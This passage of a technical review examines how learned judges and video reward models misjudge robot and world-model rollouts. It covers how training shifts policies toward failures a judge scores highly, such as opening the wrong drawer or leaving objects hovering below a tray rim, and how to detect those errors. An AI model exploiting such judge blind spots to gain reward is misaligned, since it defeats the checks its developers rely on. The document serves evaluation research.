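Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, hardly better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures in the sample were attempts that achieved nothing, which were easy to recognize.

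Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If an outcome k has frequency p(k) before training and reward r(k), its frequency afterwards is proportional to

p(k) × exp( r(k) / β ),

where a smaller β allows a larger change. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer 17% of the time and the wrong one 14%. Suppose the judge gives these outcomes 0.6 and 0.55, gives everything else 0.1, and β is 0.5. The formula then predicts 31% for the right drawer and 23% for the wrong one. Both grow at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing, even though the judge slightly prefers the right drawer. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace, and it doesn't have to score highest.

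Luo and colleagues also used the formula to make a correct prediction about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. They predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two. The instruction and the judge were the same in all three, so comparing these worlds by their instructions would not reveal that one of them rewarded stacking the decoy.

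### Finding a judge's errors

A rollout reveals an error only if it contains the behavior that the judge misjudges and someone notices that the attempt failed despite its high score. If a probe policy behaves that way with probability p, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten rollouts, that chance is 78% for the wrong drawer (p = 0.14) and 1% for a trick that the policy finds by chance once in a thousand attempts.

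Luo and colleagues' check needs only rollouts from before training, and its prediction held in all nine of their studies. But it has the same limit. An outcome with a frequency of 0 stays at 0 in the formula, but an agent in a long training run can discover behavior that the first policy never showed.

Training can also shift failures toward the cases the judge is worst at detecting. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, a robot sometimes left an object hovering over a tray instead of putting it down. After the developers used the simulator's verdicts to improve the controller, hovering became much rarer, but the judge accepted 50% of the remaining cases, up from 31%. More of the objects now hovered just below the tray's rim, where the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers in a separate test. An error rate measured on the old controller's rollouts would therefore have been too low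 for the new one.

Fortunately, a judge can score any video, including one that no agent would produce. A person can stage a rollout by playing the world and deliberately standing by the sweets. Suppose two candy stores have the same instruction but different judges, and each judge scores three staged clips:

| Clip | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the lollipop | 90 | 90 |
| Stands by the sweets | 75 | 10 |
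| Leaves by the back door | 5 | 5 |

The two worlds are 0.40 apart by the Pearson distance, which EPIC also uses. Without the middle clip, their scores would be identical and the distance would be 0. This comparison needs no training, no shared states and no access to the reward function, but it detects the difference only if someone thinks to include the middle clip.

Editing rollouts makes it possible to test one feature at a time. For the last row of their table, Luo and colleagues rendered each attempt again with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score the new frames. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have opened nothing, so it no longer got a high score. A generated world has no objects to put back, so one would have to edit the video itself. Pairing an unedited video with a different instruction is easier,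 and it shows whether the score depends on the instruction at all.

Artificial failures can make a judge look better than it is. *AgentVidBench* (2026) used fabricated but plausible records to test a judge that scores agents on answering questions about videos. The fabricated records scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for genuine ones, and the two groups' scores didn't overlap. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't give high scores for fluent writing alone. It is weaker evidence of how the judge scores genuine attempts that contain most of the right steps but still fail.

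Navasardyan and colleagues warn that an edit can leave traces, so that a model learns to recognize the editing instead of the failure. Guardian, a specialized failure detector, scored 0.85 on edited failures from a benchmark built by its own developers, but averaged 0.63 across all sources. Staged clips have a similar weakness, because people who fail on purpose tend to fail conspicuously, while a trained agent's failures may be the ones that look most like success.

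## Testing whether a representation captures the task

Staged clips can show whether a judge's score depends on a particular behavior, and the same approach can test a representation. The tester copies a world, changes one thing in the copy, and measures the distance between the representations of the two worlds. The change determines what that distance should be, so the test needs no human labels.

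The distance should stay near 0 when only the scenery changes. It should be large when the reward is for the opposite behavior or for the same events in a different order, but adding a shaping term shouldn't affect it. Whether a change in the dynamics should affect it depends on the purpose, as it did for the corridor with swapped controls.

*CG-World* (2026), a dataset and protocol for world models, defines three changes of this kind that start from the same state. One changes the scene's appearance but not its events, another changes the actions, and the third changes one or a few variables of the dynamics. The list doesn't include rewards, but they are the easiest to change, because one can attach new rewards to an existing rollout without altering its frames or actions.

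The first frame may not show how two worlds differ. *State World Models* (2026) introduces WorldState-Bench, a set of 50 paired cases. The two worlds in a pair share a first frame and a script of actions but differ in one hidden value, and a program computes in advance how each should end. The benchmark tests world models, but its pairs could also test representations. If the generated endings differ, an embedding of the whole rollout should separate the two worlds, while an embedding of their shared first frame can't.

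Changing only one thing in a generated world is hard. Replacing "forest" with "desert" in the prompt may also move the door, and random noise can make the scene different on every run. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) fixes the noise so that two rollouts differ only in an action changed partway through. Users of a closed model can't fix the noise, so they have to rely on repeated runs, as they do when comparing action scripts.

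The probe policy also has to visit states where the change has an effect. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) altered the dynamics of simple simulated worlds and estimated how much knowing about the alteration would help predict what happens next. In the states that agents visited, this benefit was about 11% of a reference value in one world and about 93% in another. A representation that shows almost no change in the first world may therefore be describing the rollouts correctly. Random key presses are a reasonable probe for controls that take effect immediately. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses them because they vary the controls as much as possible, which helps find the parts of an observation that an agent can influence.

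### The corridors as a test

The next table applies the test to the corridors. Unless a row names another probe, each rollout is two steps from M, taken by an agent trained in each world until it always presses the best key. The embeddings are idealized, and the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Representation | A–B (opposite reward) | A–C (desert) | A–D (controls swapped) | A–E (shaping term) |
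|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged frames | 0.29: the agents end in different cells | 0.64: the texture fills every frame | 0: both agents walk to R | 0: both agents walk to R |
| Video, full picture | Far: the agents walk in opposite directions | Far: the scenery differs | 0: the videos are identical | 0: the videos are identical |
| Video, full picture, "right" twice in every world | 0: the videos are identical | Far: the scenery differs | Far: the agent moves left in D | 0: the videos are identical |
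| Video, motion only | Far: the paths are opposite | 0: the paths match without the texture | 0: the paths match whichever key causes them | 0: the paths match |
| Latent action for each key, pressed from M | 0: the keys have the same effects | 0: the code leaves out the texture | 2.83: the effects are reversed | 0: the keys have the same effects |
| Average position and reward | 2: the agents stand at opposite ends | 0: positions leave out the texture | 0: positions and rewards match | 0.3: shaping changes the rewards |
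| Occupancy of cells | 1: half the samples move from R to L | 0: both agents occupy M and R | 0: the record leaves out the keys | 0: the best behavior is the same |
| Ranks of two agents, always "right" and always "left" | 1.41: the other agent wins | 0: neither agent reacts to the texture | 1.41: the other agent wins | 0: both totals fall by 1 |
| Text, goal field only | Far: the goals name opposite ends | 0: the goal is the same, if the describer ignores the desert | 0: both goals name the right end | 0: both goals name the right end |
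| Reward function, STARC with A's dynamics | 0.98: the rewards favor opposite keys | 0: the rewards match, once someone matches the cells | 0: the reward functions are identical | 0: the canonical form removes shaping |

To catalogue tasks, a representation must give a large distance for B and small distances for C, D and E. Motion-only video and occupancy do this if an agent is trained in every world, the goal description does if the describer sees the rewards, and STARC does if the reward function is readable. Averaging positions and rewards also works here, but only because E's shaping term is small.

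For predicting where A's agent will work without retraining, D should be far away too. In the table, only the ranks of the two fixed agents get all four pairs right. The two full-picture rows use the same embedding but give different results for B and D because their probes differ. Whether a representation passes the test therefore also depends on the probe.

The earlier pair with the key and the locked door swapped tests order, which none of these pairs do. The distance between those two worlds is 0 when it is computed from averaged frames that show only the agent's cell, or from an undiscounted occupancy count. A video encoder can separate them, but Alrasheed and colleagues used reversed clips to show how much encoders differ in sensitivity to order.

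### Larger changes should give larger distances

A distance is more useful if it also grows with the size of the change. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *MultiEcho*, tested this by simulating physical scenes and changing one parameter, such as the stiffness of a spring, in small steps. They recorded how five models responded and measured whether larger changes produced larger distances, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Over 24 parameters, the median for a single scene was 0.85 for the encoder of V-JEPA 2-AC, a relative of V-JEPA 2 built for robot control, and 0.39 for VideoSAUR, which represents a scene as a set of objects. Comparing the pixels of the last input frame gave 0.68, so a learned representation can do worse than raw pixels.

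Averaging over scenes can hide such a failure. When the parameter was how quickly heat spreads, a model called C-JEPA scored 0.86 on its average response over many scenes but only 0.19 in a typical single scene. The lower score is the relevant one for comparing two particular worlds.

The choice of frame also matters. In the bouncing-ball scene, the pixels of the frame in which the ball touched the ground did not predict its bounciness (R² = −0.09), but those of the next frame predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect prediction). So a rollout that ends at the decisive event may stop one frame too early.

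*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures distances between tasks that differ only in their reward. Each task sets a target speed for a simulated runner or a target position on a circle for a point. Tasks with similar goals tended to have similar embeddings. This test isolates sensitivity to reward, but it is easy because the embedding doesn't have to ignore changes in scenery.

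### Shuffled and held frames

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests video reward models, which score videos and can serve as judges. Each test pair consists of a generated video and a copy with a single change, and a model is correct if it scores the original higher. The 8,000 pairs are divided equally among eight kinds of change.

Two of the changes reuse the original video's frames. Shuffling cuts the video into six segments and reorders them so that none stays in place. Holding keeps 8 to 12 frames and repeats each one until the next kept frame, so the motion stutters. The other changes regenerate the motion between fixed frames, alter one attribute in the prompt, use fewer generation steps, or substitute a weaker generator in one of three ways. Substituting the generator changes several things at once by design, as comparisons in ordinary benchmarks do.

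The researchers also checked that an alteration changed only what it was meant to. When people compared the picture quality of whole videos with that of versions whose motion had been regenerated, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they compared single frames from matching pairs, they preferred the original in none of 17. The worse motion had made the picture seem worse. Changing any one property of a generated world can likewise affect how people judge the others, so it helps to check those separately.

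The table shows how often several models preferred the original. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Shuffled frames | Held frames | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 54.2% | 89.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 47.7% | 49.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 58.9% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted as a judge | 57.1% | 60.8% | 82.6% |
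| People | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Of the nine reward models, VideoReward did best on both frame tests. Six models scored at or below chance on shuffled frames. PickScore's failure is unsurprising because it scores frames one at a time. Ties counted as errors, which accounts for some of the lowest results. For example, VisionReward scored 27.7% on shuffled frames, but 47.4% excluding ties.

Giving the models more frames helped little with shuffling. Going from four frames to each model's maximum raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average. VideoReward gained 16.9 points at its best setting, but GPT-4.1 lost 6.6. Training on altered videos worked much better, raising accuracy on new prompts to 84.9% for one model and 89.5% for another.

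Published benchmarks did not predict these failures. Li and colleagues compared the ranking of the nine reward models on shuffled frames with their rankings on five benchmarks, two of them designed to test temporal understanding. The rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But one benchmark, GenAI-Bench, ranked the models exactly as the weaker-generator test did. Li and colleagues could predict 74.1% of its labels just from which generators had made the two videos, so a high score mostly shows that a model can recognize the better generator.

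These results measure preferences, not distances. Shuffling a video could change a model's output a lot, yet the model could still prefer the shuffled version half the time. Shuffled video also looks unnatural, whereas videos of an agent fetching a key before or after ringing a bell can both look natural. A model could therefore pass this test and still fail to distinguish those two tasks.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, changed only the speed of clips and found that an embedding can contain information that is missing from a description. A linear classifier using V-JEPA's features identified which part of a clip ran faster, or that the speeds were equal, 87% of the time. A language model that used the same encoder and was trained on captions and questions was right 34% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. It gave the same answer to a clip and its altered copy in 89% of cases.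 Adding training examples in which only a controlled change determined the answer raised its accuracy to 93%.

### Tasks with the same structure

Recorded trajectories allow a similar test when their tasks are known. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned each trajectory into 12 to 16 numbers that describe its structure. These include counts of different kinds of steps, how deeply subtasks nest and, for some domains, how often the agent fails or revisits a place. They leave out details such as object names.

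To compare two groups of trajectories, the researchers computed the Wasserstein distance between them and divided it by the variation within the groups:

R = W(G₁, G₂) / max( W(G₁, G₁′), W(G₂, G₂′) ).

G₁ and G₁′ are separate samples from the first group, and G₂ and G₂′ are separate samples from the second. The researchers counted two groups as separated if R was at least 3 and the distance stayed stable over ten random samplings.

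| Groups compared | Separated pairs |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld: six types of household task | 9 of 15 |
| BabyAI: five kinds of instruction in a grid world | 9 of 10 |
| ALFWorld, a science simulation and a shopping site | 3 of 3 |
| BridgeData: seven robot-arm skills | 9 of 21 |
| Shopping by people and by GPT-4 | 1 of 1 |
| Code agents: two combinations of model and software | 2 of 2 |

The method had trouble separating tasks that share a sequence of subgoals. Heating an object and cooling one had the lowest ratio, 1.48. In BabyAI, the pair it did not separate was putting one object next to another and picking up an object before going to another, with a ratio of 2.92. Many of the robot-arm skills also overlapped, because people demonstrated the same skill in very different ways.

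Zhang and colleagues designed their numbers to capture structure, so they expected a small distance between heating and cooling. That small distance is an error when sorting worlds by task, because an agent learns something different in a world that rewards a hot mug than in one that rewards a cold mug. The same problem occurs in corridors A and B, where the trained agents each make one move and then push against a wall, so counts of moves and blocked moves put these opposite tasks at distance 0.

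The method also separated groups that did the same tasks, so much of the shift between two groups can come from who acted. The ratio between shopping by people and shopping by GPT-4 was 4.11. The ratio between the code agents was 3.58 even on problems that both had solved, but they used different models as well as different software. For one model run in two software setups on the same problems, the ratio was 2.19, below the threshold.

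Text embeddings can have the opposite problem and weight objects too heavily. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) searched a collection of ALFWorld trajectories for ones with the same type of task as a query but a different object. With a Qwen embedding model, the top result met both conditions for only 10.0% of queries in one test set and 21.8% in the other. With a Gemini model, the figures were 5.0% and 20.5%. These results show that shared words can outweigh information about the task. The embeddings may still contain that information, because a top result with the right type of task but the same object would also count as a miss.

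### Comparing distances with training results

A developer choosing training worlds also wants to know whether agents learn the same thing from worlds that are close together in a representation. DIPLR's good results in mazes were indirect evidence that its distances reflect this. A more direct check is to train an agent in one world and measure how much it improves in another.

Zhu and colleagues used six visual puzzles to test whether training on one task improves accuracy on another. Training a model on a puzzle about rotating matrices raised its accuracy on one about spiral matrices from 18.8% to 45.8%. Training on the spiral puzzle itself raised it slightly less, to 43.5%. Training on the rotation puzzle hardly changed accuracy on questions about tic-tac-toe. A representation meant for choosing training worlds should therefore place the two matrix puzzles close together.

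The experiment also gives a reason to consider appearance. When the researchers replaced the images with text and kept the rules, one model trained on all six puzzles did 1.3% worse than six separately trained models. With images, it did 10.7% worse. Training on the same tasks together can therefore have different effects depending on how the agent observes them.

In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar behavior predicts this kind of transfer. They trained a language agent only on WebShop, a simulated shop, and tracked its scores there and in three other environments. A judge model tagged every rollout with behaviors from a fixed list, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action. The tag counts formed a profile for each environment. Similarity between an environment's profile and that of the WebShop training rollouts had a rank correlation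 of 0.60 with improvement in the three other environments. Similarity between training gradients, the directions in which each environment would change the model's weights, had a correlation of 0.18. When the agent trained on database queries instead, the correlations were 0.47 for profiles and 0.20 for gradients.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from repeated measurements of the same three environments. The judge also received every rollout's reward and used it to decide whether to list good behaviors or mistakes. If the agent succeeds more often in two environments, their profiles will both contain more good behaviors and may become more similar for that reason alone. Profiles of good behaviors alone were also unreliable, with a correlation of −0.52 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second.

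### Ability-aware Environment Selection

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing systems often judge the variety of their environments by text embeddings or clustering. Zhu and colleagues, whose method is called Ability-aware Environment Selection, compared such methods with one based on behavior. Their study is the most direct comparison of representations by training outcome.

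The researchers had GPT-5 identify abilities in 40 trajectories from each of 200 environments, merge those that meant the same thing, and separate core abilities, such as planning a path, from minor ones, such as formatting an answer. After dropping rare abilities, they built each environment's ability profile by recording how often each remaining ability occurred and which abilities followed which. The profiles contained 72 core abilities in total.

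The method then builds a training set one environment at a time. For each candidate e, it computes

gain(e) = N(e) − max sim(P_e, P_s) − max [ max(0, −cos(g_e, g_s)) ],

and adds the candidate with the highest gain. N(e) is the weighted number of abilities that the set doesn't yet cover, P is a profile, g is a training gradient, and the outer maxima run over the environments s already in the set. The second term penalizes redundancy, and the third penalizes conflict between gradients. Selection stops when the set covers all the core abilities, which took 30 environments.

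For comparison, the researchers embedded either the environments' descriptions or their code. In each case, they picked 30 environments by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. They trained a small model on each set and tested it on 30 environments that no method had used for training. The scores are out of 100, and the last column averages the relative changes in the two scores.

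| Selection method | Environments | Single-answer tasks | Multi-step tasks | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.8 | 9.5 | – |
| Random within categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2% |
| Descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.8% |
| Code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 19.5% |
| Full method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3% |
| Without the redundancy term | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 25.3% |
| Without the conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 2.8% |

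Zhu and colleagues conclude that descriptions and code don't capture the abilities an agent needs. Their full method did best on both kinds of task, but without the conflict term (last row), the ability profiles did no better overall than descriptions and worse than code. They matched code on single-answer tasks and left the model worse at multi-step tasks than before training. The conflict term uses gradients, which don't depend on the profiles, so a fair test would also add it to the selections by description and code.

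The redundancy term uses the similarity between profiles, so the drop from 40.3% to 25.3% without it is better evidence that the profiles help. But removing either term also changed the number of environments. Total training stayed the same, so each of the 41 environments received about a quarter less training than each of the 30.

All 200 environments are programmed puzzles and games, such as sudoku, poker and small mazes. Of the 30 that the full method selected, 22 require a single answer, so their trajectories contain no sequence of moves. Code may have done better than descriptions because it contains the exact rules and scoring. A video-generated world has no such code to embed, and its rules may change during an episode, so these methods could rank differently there.
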